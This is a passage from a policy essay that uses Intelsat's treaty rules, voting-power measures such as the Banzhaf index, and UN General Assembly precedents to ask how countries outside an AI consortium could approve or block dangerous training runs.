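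The Assembly's power over specialised services is the most useful precedent here. When such a service needed new or modified satellites, Intelsat had to get the Assembly's authorisation before it began buying anything. The Board had to supply details of the cost, the benefits, the technical problems and the likely effects on other services. This gave member states a binding, informed vote on a project. But the power covered only services at the edge of Intelsat's business, and the Assembly could also authorise projects through a general rule, which might have let a whole class of them through at once.

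Small signatories also had a say over how large the system could grow. The treaty package set a ceiling of 500 million dollars on the members' net capital contributions and outstanding commitments. The Board could exceed this by 10%, but any further increase needed a two-thirds vote in the Meeting of Signatories, where each signatory had one vote. If all 109 signatories of the mid-1980s had voted, 37 could have blocked such an increase, and at the minimum share they would together have held less than 2% of the investment. Loans counted towards the ceiling, so the Board could not avoid the vote by borrowing.

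Small signatories rarely had a reason to use this power against growth, since a bigger system served them too. An AI consortium could put a similar ceiling on the computing power of its largest training run. Each move to a more capable model would then need wide consent, even if the members with the most votes controlled all other decisions. Like the threshold for danger, the ceiling would have to fall as algorithms improved.

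The amendment rules also favoured small members. Once the Assembly had approved an amendment, it had to be ratified either by two-thirds of the states with two-thirds of the investment, or by 85% of the states regardless of investment. With 109 members, 93 could have bound the other 16, even if the United States was one of them. A state that objected could leave on three months' notice. A similar rule would be less useful to small members of an AI consortium, because the state with most of the data centres could leave and keep training.

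### Countries that used the system without joining

Non-members had three protections. The strongest was that Intelsat had to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of service, member or not. The Board set the other terms of access for non-members, within general rules on non-discrimination that the signatories approved.

Non-signatories who used the system could also complain, under Article VIII(b)(vii) of the 1971 treaty. They had to send the complaint through the Board, even if it was about the Board itself. The Meeting of Signatories could then "consider and express its views", but it could not order a remedy. States that had never joined could not use arbitration.

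Only users of the satellites had this right. A country that neither joined nor used the system had no way to complain, even if Intelsat's decisions affected it. The same wording in an AI consortium's charter would protect the consortium's foreign customers but leave out people who bought nothing from it and could still die in an accident.

The rule on equal charges protected non-members better than the complaint procedure did because it left the Board little discretion. The closest equivalent for risk would be a charter rule that fixed the outsider weight at 1 in every assessment of a training run. But this rule would be easier to evade than one on prices, which customers can check. The consortium could apply the required weight and still get the answer it wanted by lowering its estimate of the chance of an accident.

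For most countries, the practical way to get a voice in Intelsat was to join. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, could join without the existing members' permission. The minimum investment share was 0.05%, even for a country that did not use the system. At the original capital ceiling, this would have cost at most about $250,000, on which Intelsat aimed to pay a return. In exchange, the country got a full vote in the Assembly, another in the Meeting of Signatories, and the chance to share a governor.

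Countries could join Intelsat for a small fee, which gave them a vote but also rights to use its inventions and technical information. An AI consortium could not safely share its technology so widely, because the information might help someone build a dangerous model. It would have to grant votes without access to the technology, while still giving the new voters enough evidence to judge a training run.

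### How the Assembly judged rival systems

The hardest question before the Assembly was whether members could set up satellite systems that competed with Intelsat. Equal charges meant busy routes helped pay for quiet ones. If rich members moved their traffic elsewhere, the remaining countries might have to pay more. This resembles the outsiders' problem, since a powerful state would get most of the benefit of its decision while much of the harm would fall on weaker countries.

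In the treaty negotiations, the United States wanted members to promise not to use any other system for international public services. France and others wanted to allow regional systems. The compromise was Article XIV(d), which required a member to supply all relevant information and consult the Assembly through the Board before it set up or used a separate international system. The Assembly then had six months to report whether the system would interfere technically with Intelsat's, cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", or make direct links between members harder to establish.

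Much of this was well designed on paper. Consultation came before the new system existed, there was a deadline, and, as Schwartz explains, the member proposing the system had the burden of proof. But the Assembly could only make recommendations. Intelsat held that members had to consider the recommendations in good faith and explain any decision to ignore them. The United States indicated that a negative finding would not bind it if it believed it had met its obligations in good faith.

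By Schwartz's count, Intelsat had considered six separate systems by the mid-1980s and found that none would do significant harm. They included a European network, an Arab one, an Indonesian one that served several neighbours, and Algeria's use of the Soviet system. In several cases Intelsat expected to lose little or no traffic. Bermuda got favourable treatment for its television link to the United States because it was small and had limited resources.

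The Assembly never rejected a proposal, perhaps because it would approve anything, or perhaps because members brought only harmless proposals. Both explanations are plausible. Some of these systems served places that Intelsat could not have served economically. But many members also had their own systems to get approved, which gave them a reason to be lenient with one another.

The Assembly's test for economic harm was also unclear. In a 1985 order, parts of which Japan's space agency JAXA reproduces, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) noted that the treaty did not define significant economic harm. The word "significant" was a compromise between "substantial" and "any". Intelsat's director general proposed clearer criteria in 1984, including a cap on the total traffic that each country's separate systems could take from Intelsat over ten years. The cap would have addressed the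 risk that several systems, each harmless alone, might together do serious damage. The United States opposed rigid numerical tests, and the Board did not adopt the proposal.

The FCC then worked out its own definition, under which harm was significant only if Intelsat's expected return on capital fell below what investors could earn without risk. So the government that wanted to allow rival systems was also deciding how much harm would count against them. A scaling policy that required only "adequate" safeguards would likewise let a party that wanted to scale decide what counted as adequate. The problem of small steps would also recur, since each training run might look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

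The United States changed its policy on 28 November 1984, when Reagan (1984) declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". He also promised to consult Intelsat, but he had settled the general question before the Assembly considered any of the new American systems.

The duty to consult could not stop the US policy, but it did make the policy less harmful to other members. Partly to meet its treaty obligations, the US government barred the new systems from connecting to the public telephone network, which protected Intelsat's main source of income. The FCC approved three applications conditionally in 1985 but, as the order reproduced by JAXA shows, it would not license the companies to launch or operate until the consultation was complete.

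The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later listed two of the original applicants, PanAmSat and Orion, among the private systems in operation. For much of Intelsat's early life, American control of rockets had probably restrained competitors more than Article XIV did. Forethought notes that a 1965 presidential directive prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States, and that Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

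Article XIV(g) exempted separate satellites used "solely for national security purposes", and Schwartz describes a highly sophisticated American military network that fell outside the treaty. For an AI consortium, this exemption could be broad enough to make the rule ineffective. A model that a government trains for military research may be able to do almost anything else, whereas a military satellite does not become a telephone network by itself. The model could also cause an accident whatever its original purpose.

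### What happened to these rights after 2001

Competition eventually made the equal-charges rule work against the countries it had helped. Forethought explains that Intelsat had to cut prices on busy routes, and the rule gave poorer countries the same cuts. Rich members lost interest in paying for this, especially after the Cold War, and supported privatisation.

The members kept the Assembly in a separate body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which has 149 member states and charges them nothing. ITSO is supposed to make sure the private company keeps serving the whole world, including countries that depend on its satellites. That company has been SES since it bought Intelsat in July 2025.

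But the states no longer own the system, and their protection depends partly on contracts. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) notes that the contract protecting these dependent customers, known as "lifeline" users, is no longer in force, and calls for measures to ensure the company still meets its obligations to them. If an AI consortium sold its models or data centres, outsiders could lose their rights in the same way. The charter should forbid any transfer unless the buyer accepts the same duties, and should let outsiders enforce those duties directly against the buyer.

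### Adapting Intelsat's rules to dangerous training runs

Satellites gave other countries a kind of leverage that AI does not. An international satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so even the United States needed foreign consent. Under the U.S. Code (2011), at least one foreign authority had to authorise a separate系统 before the State Department consulted Intelsat about it. A consortium can train a model without a counterpart in another country, though it would still need its chip suppliers.

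The harms also differ in how well they can be measured and corrected. Intelsat's engineers could measure radio interference, and both systems suffered from it, so the two sides had good reason to solve it together. Lost traffic was harder to predict, but members could see a mistake in the accounts and correct it later. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe as precisely, and there may be no opportunity to correct a mistake. A weak review that was tolerable for satellites is therefore much less acceptable for a run past the dangerous threshold.

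The rule on specialised services is a better starting point than Article XIV(d), because it required permission. The draft clause in the previous section left the outsiders' rights to an Article [B]. A version based on Intelsat's rule might read:

1. The Consortium shall obtain the authorisation of the Outsiders' Body before it commits money to a training run that is likely to pass the dangerous threshold, and in any case before the run starts.
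2. Its request shall set out the cost, the expected benefits, the safety evidence and the possible losses to non-members.
3. The Outsiders' Body shall decide on each run separately. Authorisation requires two-thirds of the states voting, each with one vote.
4. This article also applies to runs that a member carries out alone, including runs for national security.

The words "in any case before the run starts" are necessary because a consortium may already have everything it needs to train a new model. Intelsat had to buy a new satellite before it could launch one, which gave members an obvious moment to object. A data centre running an old model can start training a new one the next day, without a purchase that anyone would notice. The Outsiders' Body would therefore need continuous information about how the consortium was using its chips.

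Paragraph 4 would probably meet the most resistance. Governments exempted their military satellites from a treaty about telephone calls, and they would be at least as protective of military AI. If they insisted on an exemption, keeping the details of a military run secret from most outsiders would be safer than removing the run from review. Outsiders could choose a few inspectors to examine the run under secrecy rules and report only whether it met the safety conditions.

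## Giving outsiders shares and votes

Intelsat's members each had one vote on specialised services, whatever they had invested. In Intelsat for AGI, MacAskill would instead give outsiders some of the project's equity, and votes go with equity. Forethought divides it like this:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for countries in good standing, half split equally between countries and half by population
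- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals

A member's votes may never be able to change a decision. From 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes to pass. The other five members had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, so their votes in favour always added up to an even number and could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Other decisions also needed the support of four of the six states. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that Luxembourg could change the result of these in only one case, when the three large states were in favour and the other two small ones were against.

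The same test works for any group of votes. If the group could never change the result by switching sides, however the other voters split, its votes are no protection.

### When the outsiders' 10% could change a result

The United States can pass ordinary decisions alone, and the draft treaty probably treats the start of a training run as one of them. Suppose instead that members have agreed to treat runs past the dangerous threshold as major decisions. In the main text of MacAskill's note, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

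Blocking a decision then requires a share above 33.3%. The outsiders' 10% and the 23% for sale add up to 33%, a third of a percentage point too little. The United States and the other eight founders hold the remaining 67% and can pass anything they agree on.

If the eight other founders always vote together, the outsiders' 10% never changes the outcome. A proposal the United States supports passes without outside votes if the eight also support it, and fails the founders' test if they don't, however the outsiders vote.

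Outsiders have a chance only when the eight split. Suppose each of them has an equal share (1.875%), the United States is in favour, and the buyers of the 23% are against:

| Other founders in favour | Votes without outsiders | Votes with outsiders | Enough founders? | Are outsiders decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.5% | 69.5% | No | No |
| 5 | 61.4% | 71.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 63.3% | 73.3% | Yes | Yes |
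| 7 | 65.1% | 75.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 67.0% | 77.0% | Yes | No |

Outsiders' votes decide the outcome when five, six or seven of the eight side with the United States. Without the founders' test, as in the draft treaty, they would also decide it when three or four do.

This generously assumes that all the outsiders vote together. There are 184 UN members besides the nine founders. If all were in good standing, India and China would each get about 1% of the votes, Bangladesh about 0.14%, and a country of ten thousand people about 0.03%. When seven founders side with the United States, the supporters are only 1.5 percentage points short, so India and China together could pass the proposal even if the other 182 opposed it.

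Who buys the 23% also matters, because companies and individuals may own shares but may not vote. If only voting shares counted, and companies and individuals held all of the 23% or nobody had bought it yet, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test alone. With the founders' test it would still need five other founders, but under the draft treaty's wording it could take every major decision by itself.

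With the founders' test in place, outsiders could not decide a vote until governments had bought just over 15 of the 23 points. Any six founders that include the United States have 61.4 votes, which is at least two-thirds of the total until the total passes 92. Since the shares are meant to pay for successive training runs, the outsiders' votes would not affect decisions on the early runs and might start to matter only for the later ones.

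The charter could avoid this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, including shares that nobody can vote. The 23% that can't be voted would then have the same effect as votes against, and the outsiders would need only one founder's help to block a major decision. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether the two-thirds is measured against all equity or only the shares that can be voted.

### Whether the reserved shares carry votes

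It isn't clear that outsiders would get any votes. The draft makes votes proportional to equity and excludes only companies and individuals, which suggests that the reserved 10% carries votes. But it lists "influence over the decisions" among the benefits members receive beyond those for non-members. The benefits promised to countries in good standing are a fraction of the profits, access to some models, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and commitments not to violate their sovereignty.

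If the reserved shares carry no votes and governments buy the whole 23%, the United States has 57.8% of the votes and outsiders have none.

Non-member states would have no seat on the board either. Forethought limits seats to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and the reserved shares are a gift rather than an investment. Even if gifts counted, only India would qualify, with a share barely above 1%.

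Members could also take the votes away by deciding that a country is no longer in good standing. This counts as a major decision, which the United States and the other founders can make without anyone else's agreement. If the votes are meant as a protection, the charter would have to state that the shares carry them and let an independent body, rather than the members, decide when a country has lost its standing.

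### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf index turns this kind of check into a number. It is named after the American jurist John Banzhaf, who began work on it in 1965, although the British scientist Lionel Penrose had published the main idea in 1946. For each voter, count the combinations of other voters' choices in which that voter would decide the result. Call this count η. With n voters,

$$\text{chance of being decisive}=\frac{\eta_i}{2^{\,n-1}}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf index}=\frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

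The first figure, Penrose's measure, is the probability that voter i is decisive if everyone else votes by coin toss. The second is voter i's share of all decisive positions.

Take eleven voters in Intelsat for AGI: the United States, eight equal founders, the buyers as one bloc and the outsiders as another. The ten voters other than the outsiders can split in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. The outsiders are decisive only if the United States is in favour, the buyers are against, and five, six or seven of the eight founders are in favour. There are 56 ways to choose five founders from eight, 28 ways to choose six and 8 ways to choose seven, which makes 92. The same method gives the other rows:

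| Voter | Votes | Decisive combinations | Chance of being decisive | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 280 | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Each other founder | 1.875% | 106 | 10.4% | 8.1% |
| Buyers, as a bloc | 23% | 92 | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Outsiders, as a bloc | 10% | 92 | 9.0% | 7.0% |

The buyers have more than twice as many votes as the outsiders but the same power. A small founder such as New Zealand, with less than 2% of the votes, has more power than all the outsiders together, because the founders' test counts it as one founder out of nine.

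As *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains, the coin tosses measure the power that comes from the rules alone, leaving out diplomacy, alliances and what each voter wants. They don't forecast how members would vote, and here they make the outsiders look stronger than they would be. If the eight founders tossed coins, they would all agree only once in 128 votes. Because they are mostly close allies, they would all agree far more often than that, and whenever they do, the outsiders' votes make no difference.

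Felsenthal and Machover also warn against using the Banzhaf index to compare two rules, since it gives only relative power. Penrose's measure is the right one for that comparison. By that measure, dropping the founders' test, as the draft treaty does, raises the outsiders' chance of being decisive from 9.0% to 21.3%.

Even that figure combines the power to block a proposal with the power to get one passed, so it can mislead someone who mainly wants to stop dangerous runs. The sociologist James Coleman measured blocking separately. His "power to prevent action" is the share of winning combinations that a voter could break by switching sides. For the United States it is 100%, since nothing passes without the US vote. For the outsiders it is 33% with the founders' test and 30% without. Dropping the test therefore makes outsiders decisive more often but slightly less able to block proposals,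 because many more proposals pass.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how badly the Banzhaf index can measure a veto. The United States has 16.49% of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors and is the only country that can block a decision alone when 85% is required. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculates that the US index is 23.26% when decisions need half the votes, but only 2.91% when they need 85%. Germany, with 5.31% of the votes, also scores 2.91% at the 85% threshold. The scores match because most random combinations of members that reach 85% only just reach it, so nearly all of them would also fall below the threshold without Germany. Outsiders negotiating a charter should therefore check first whether they have a blocking share, and use the index only if they don't.

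### Designs that would create a blocking share

Petróczy points out that voting thresholds are usually easier to change than voting weights, which tend to be tied to money. But giving a 10% bloc the power to block would require a threshold above 90%. Any six of the eight smaller founders could then block too, as could the buyers. That might be tolerable for a vote on whether to start a run, where disagreement means no run. It would be a bad rule for adopting or tightening a safety policy, because a few members could also block that.

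The table shows some other possibilities. It assumes that outsiders vote together and that runs past the dangerous threshold need two-thirds of the votes.

| Design | Outsiders' votes on a run | Can they block it alone? | Does the US keep its majority on ordinary decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan, with governments buying all of the 23% | 10% | No | Yes |
| Outsiders also get the 23% | 33% | No | Yes |
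| Outsiders get the 23% and one more point from the smaller founders | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| Each reserved share has five votes, on these runs only | 35.7% | Yes | Yes |
| One vote per person, on all decisions | 90.6% | Yes | No |
| A majority in a separate chamber of outsiders is also required | 10%, plus the chamber | Yes | Yes |

A larger reserved share would let the outsiders block a decision by themselves only if it exceeded one-third. Tripling it to 30% would not be enough. Raising it to 34% would be, but the project would have to give away the shares it planned to sell, which make up about a quarter of the equity that anyone pays for.

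Extra votes per share are cheaper because they don't affect who gets the profits. With five votes for each reserved share, outsiders would have 50 of 140 votes (35.7%). Four votes per share would give them 40 of 130 (30.8%), which would be too few if governments bought all of the 23%. With five, the United States would fall to 37.1% of the vote on these runs but keep its 52% for everything else.

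The rules could use population to divide the outsiders' shares or to set votes. Dividing the reserved 10% entirely by population would double India's share to about 2%, but the bloc would still have 10%. If every person in the world had an equal vote, the outsiders could approve runs as well as block them without any founder's consent. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, so those two governments could block any run even if every other outsider wanted it. If population determined 29% of the votes and equity the rest, outsiders would just reach a third of the votes, assuming that few people live in the countries that buy in.

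A separate chamber is the cleanest design for this purpose. Each outside state would have one vote, and a training run would need a majority there as well as the members' approval. Some treaties already use chambers. The chamber's power to prevent action is 100%, against 33% for the reserved votes, but it couldn't force the members to train anything. Members also wouldn't have to give up any equity. With 184 outside states, 92 refusals would block a run, however small those states were. If that seemed too easy, the charter could require the objecting states to represent a minimum share of the outsiders' population.

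All these designs depend on outsiders voting together, and Luxembourg's experience suggests how they might do so. Luxembourg belonged to a close economic union with Belgium and the Netherlands. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, if the three settled their position by majority and then voted as one, Luxembourg would gain real power under the rule that otherwise gave it none. Outsiders could make a similar pact with sympathetic founders. However, four founders can already block a major decision by making it fail the founders' test. An outsider that had won over four founders would therefore not need votes of its own to block a decision, and one that had won over fewer would still need help from the buyers.

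### Buying shares in AI companies

Outsiders could also gain votes by buying shares. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies, probably American, in which people and governments around the world could own shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, would be welcome to invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and says he does not have very high conviction in it.

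Votes would depend on the type of share. Bostrom suggests, for example, three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote shares going to founders and other key parties. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes, and a country that had bought 20% of the company in one-vote shares would have 1.8%.

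Shareholders don't normally vote on training runs. They elect directors and approve things like mergers, and the directors and managers decide what to build. Outside investors would therefore need enough votes to choose the board, or a clause in the company's charter requiring their consent to a dangerous run. Bostrom wants stronger corporate governance than usual, but he doesn't propose such a clause.

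The host government would have far more power than outside shareholders would. It could block a development or shut down work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. In the discussion of *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, Bostrom calls this a "dual veto" because a project needs the support of both the company and the host government. Outsiders would hold neither veto. The United States can also review foreign investments, and may cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Washington could use those powers against investors who tried to stop a training run it wanted.

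Outsiders would have to buy their shares. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence each, but asks what the alternative is. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, so his model would spread ownership more widely than nationalisation would. It compares less favourably with Intelsat for AGI, which would give shares to poor countries for free.

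Charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds already have trillions at stake in frontier AI. But a saver whose pension fund owns AI shares usually has no say in how the fund votes them. Bostrom notes that just three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

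Buying newly issued shares also helps pay for the training runs that outsiders might want to stop. One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggests that countries buy only existing shares on the stock market, which would give the company no new money.

Open Global Investment may achieve its aims of sharing ownership and calming rivalry between states, but it isn't designed to stop training. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports Bostrom's view that pausing AI would fit better in a different proposal.

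### The case for small shares

The main argument for giving outsiders only 10% is that the United States might refuse to join if they got more, which could leave them with no organisation to vote in. MacAskill puts political feasibility first among his aims.

Some evidence supports this. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, concludes that weighted voting makes it easier to attract powerful states but exposes weaker ones to exploitation. One of its examples is the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-seabed mining and, without weighted voting, failed to get the United States to join. Petróczy cites work by Blomberg and Broz showing that rich countries are more willing to pay into the IMF when votes depend on contributions.

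But this is mainly an argument about who runs the organisation. A chamber that voted only on runs past the dangerous threshold would leave the United States with its 52% on contracts, budgets and everything else. MacAskill also already asks the United States to accept some blocks. Under his founders' test, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which have 90 million people between them, could together stop a major decision, while the 184 states outside the group, with 7.4 billion people, could not. This shows that a block by countries with few votes is compatible with the plan. It doesn't prove that Washington would accept a block by a chamber of outsiders, which it may well trust less than those four allies.

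The second argument is speed. A small group can reach agreement sooner, and a majority shareholder can decide without long negotiations. Companies would be quicker still to set up. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* estimates that Bostrom's model would take months and an Intelsat for AGI would take years. That is a serious advantage if dangerous models are close. Speed matters less once the project is running, because the lead MacAskill wants is meant to leave time for slowing down, and some of that time could reasonably be used to let outsiders vote on a dangerous run.

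The size of the outsiders' share would matter even if the consortium usually decided by consensus, as international organisations often do. The World Trade Organization, for example, rarely votes. But Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that governments seeking consensus still bargain "in the shadow of the vote", because they know what the formal rules allow if talks fail. With 10%, the outsiders would usually be bargaining with members who could go ahead without them. With a blocking share of 34%, or a chamber of their own, they could get changes to a run without having to vote against it.

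## Oversight by the UN General Assembly

States outside the consortium already have a forum of sorts in the UN General Assembly. Each of its 193 member states has one vote, and a consortium of MacAskill's nine founders would leave out 184 of them. Using the Assembly would avoid a long negotiation over who sits in a new body and how it votes. But the Assembly can bind almost nobody except the UN's own staff, and the proposals that would involve it in AI give it only a small role.

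### What the AI proposals ask of the Assembly

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a treaty organisation that would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate a shared research programme. Its "General Assembly" would be IAIGO's own body, in which companies and civil society groups would sit alongside member states. The proposal gives the UN General Assembly no role, though the UN Security Council would support enforcement.

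IAIGO's assembly would be fairly strong. It would elect the Executive Council, approve the budget jointly with that council, and ratify major policies. Critical decisions would need a two-thirds majority. Countries with advanced AI would get 100 votes each, plus more for their technological contributions. Second-tier countries would get 50 each, plus more for population, and third-tier countries 25 each. Companies and civil society would share 200. If the tiers had 10, 40 and 143 countries, the third tier would hold 53% of all votes, before the additions for technology and population, and could block any critical decision.

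The supplements could shrink that share a good deal, because the only limit on them is a rule that no member or coalition may have more than 40% of the votes. (Read literally, this rule makes decisions by two-thirds impossible, since any two-thirds majority is a coalition with more than 40%. Christoph presumably means formal blocs.)

A training run would probably never come to that vote. Research teams would submit their plans to a Scientific Advisory Board and an Ethics and Equity Commission, which would approve or refuse them before development began. The assembly would influence these decisions mainly by electing the people who make them. It could hardly vote on every run IAIGO monitors, because monitoring would start at 1,000 petaflop-days (about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP), less than a ten-thousandth of MacAskill's threshold.

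The UN's own Assembly does appear in a 2025 report by nine experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former presidents of that body, commissioned it. As The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) explains, the experts want the Assembly to hold a session on AGI. According to the extracts that dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, reprints, the session would consider:

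- an observatory to track AGI research and give member states early warnings;
- a system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy;
- a framework convention with tiers of risk, "red lines or tripwires" and joint research facilities for riskier systems;
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

The observatory offers only reporting. The joint facilities are closer to a consortium, but the recommendation gives the Assembly no vote on what they would train. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a separate proposal, describes such a laboratory in more detail, as the only place allowed to develop very high-risk AI, with a council that could make the key political decisions. The Assembly might host the negotiations for such a convention, but the states that joined would then run it.

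A majority of UN members (97 states) can demand a special session under Article 20 of the Charter, but they have not done so for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides that the experts' chair prepared for the former presidents a year later, still lists a request for a session as an item for discussion.

Hausenloy and Dennis, who both also worked on the MAGIC plan, come closest to letting outsiders decide how much danger is acceptable. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), they suggested that UN member states use the Assembly's 2023 session to endorse a worldwide consultation on AI's risks and the pace of its development. After regional meetings on four continents, a UN advisory body would write a report, and perhaps a draft Universal Declaration on AI for a summit in 2024.

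In the worked example, such a consultation might conclude that no run should have an accident probability above 5%, but members could still apply their own limit of 20%. Hausenloy and Dennis accept this. They want the UN to build norms instead of regulating, since it lacks technical staff, moves slowly and has little authority over companies. They argue that the important players might dismiss it if it overreached too early. One advantage they see in the Assembly is that most of its members have no stake in the success of the leading laboratories.

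None of the three proposals would give the UN General Assembly a vote that could stop a training run:

| Proposal | Reports | Electing a board | Budget | Acceptable risk | Blocking a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph (IAIGO's own assembly) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the council | Through major policies | No vote on single runs |
| 2025 expert report (UN Assembly) | Yes, as early warnings | No | No | Could discuss red lines | No |
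| Hausenloy and Dennis (UN Assembly) | Yes, on the consultation | No | No | Yes, without legal force | No |

### What the Assembly can do under the Charter

Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter let the Assembly discuss almost anything and make recommendations about it. Article 10 covers any matter within the Charter's scope, Article 11 covers peace and disarmament, and Article 13 covers studies and international cooperation. Article 14 covers any situation likely to impair "the general welfare or friendly relations among nations", which would include a dangerous training run. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them, though in practice the Assembly often makes them anyway.

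The General Assembly's recommendations don't bind states, however large the majority. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, membership and elections to its organs.

Under Article 18, the Assembly needs a two-thirds majority for budgets, recommendations on peace and security, and other important questions. It counts only the states that vote yes or no. If all 193 members voted, 129 would be enough. By the UN's population estimates for 2024, the 129 smallest members have about 710 million people, just under 9% of the world's population, and could outvote the other 64. The 65 smallest, with fewer than 80 million people, or about 1% of the total, could block a two-thirds decision.

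Real votes rarely divide this way, but a large majority of states may still represent few people, which makes a resolution easier to dismiss. The minimum population suggested for a separate chamber would help here too, and setting it at half the world's people would not give India and China a joint veto.

Article 17 of the UN Charter gives the Assembly control over the UN budget, which is about 3.5 billion dollars a year for regular expenses. This would give the Assembly strong power over a laboratory that the UN paid for, but not over a consortium with its own money, whose largest training run might cost hundreds of times the UN's regular budget. Even for the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, the Assembly can only examine the administrative budget and make recommendations.

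The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI agency, and it deals with the Assembly mainly by reporting to it. Its statute requires an annual report, which the Assembly debates and normally takes note of in a resolution. The agency's own members elect much of its board and approve its budget. If a country breaks its safeguards obligations, the board reports this to the Assembly and the Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions.

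An annual report would come too late for the Assembly to influence a training run. The IAEA's report for one calendar year usually reaches the Assembly towards the end of the next. On that schedule, delegates would debate a run begun in January 2027 around November 2028. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, training an equally capable model would by then take about a seventh as much computation.

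Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. It could ask whether states may expose the rest of the world to a serious risk of catastrophe without its consent. The Court took 19 months to give the Assembly its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and about 28 months to give its 2025 opinion on climate change. That is too slow for a decision about a single training run, so the Assembly would need to ask well in advance. The opinion would not be binding, but it could influence national courts and give reluctant consortium members a reason to object.

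The stronger route is for states to agree by treaty to obey the Assembly. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy is a precedent. In it, Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to accept the Assembly's recommendation on the future of Italy's African colonies if they couldn't settle the matter themselves within a year. They couldn't, and in 1949 the Assembly recommended that Libya become independent by the start of 1952. Libya became independent a week before that deadline.

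An AI charter could contain the same promise about runs past the dangerous threshold. This wouldn't require amending the UN Charter, since the obligation would come from the consortium's own treaty. However, the four powers made their promise when they were deadlocked and none of them could be sure of getting its way. A consortium in which the United States has a majority would have less reason to make such a promise. Even a vote by all the world's governments can also override the people most affected. The Assembly went on to recommend joining Eritrea to Ethiopia against the wishes of many Eritreans, who later fought for thirty years to leave.

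### The Marshall Islands after Bravo

The Marshall Islanders had a closer legal relationship with the UN than outsiders to an AI consortium would have. The United States governed their islands under a UN trusteeship and had promised to protect their health. The islanders could petition the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised such territories. Because the islands were a "strategic" territory, the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, held final authority instead of the General Assembly.

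On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout reached inhabited atolls, and people on Rongelap suffered burns and radiation sickness before the Americans evacuated them two days later.

In April the islanders petitioned the Trusteeship Council to have the tests stopped at once. If the tests were absolutely necessary, they asked for safety measures, evacuation before each explosion and payment for lost property. The Council took up the second request, and in July it urged the United States to take precautions if it considered more tests necessary. Half of the Council's members, including the United States, governed trust territories, so the Council was not neutral. A second petition in 1956 had much the same result. The United States exploded another 50 nuclear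 devices in the islands between 1956 and 1958.

The petitions may have strengthened the case for precautions and compensation, but the United States was already under other pressure to provide them. The Bravo test had also contaminated American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, causing an uproar in Japan. The United States had enlarged the exclusion zone before the Council gave its view. It stopped testing in late 1958 under a moratorium with Britain and the Soviet Union.

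The General Assembly's most useful contribution was probably scientific. In 1955, amid worldwide alarm about fallout, it set up a committee to collect and assess evidence on radiation. The committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 gave rival governments a shared set of figures, and in 1963 the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere. It is hard to say how much the figures contributed to the ban. Fallout was also turning up in milk and children's teeth in the testing countries, so even governments that cared only about their own people had a reason to stop. Similar evidence of a danger confined to the Pacific might have had much less effect.

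### French tests in the Sahara and the Pacific

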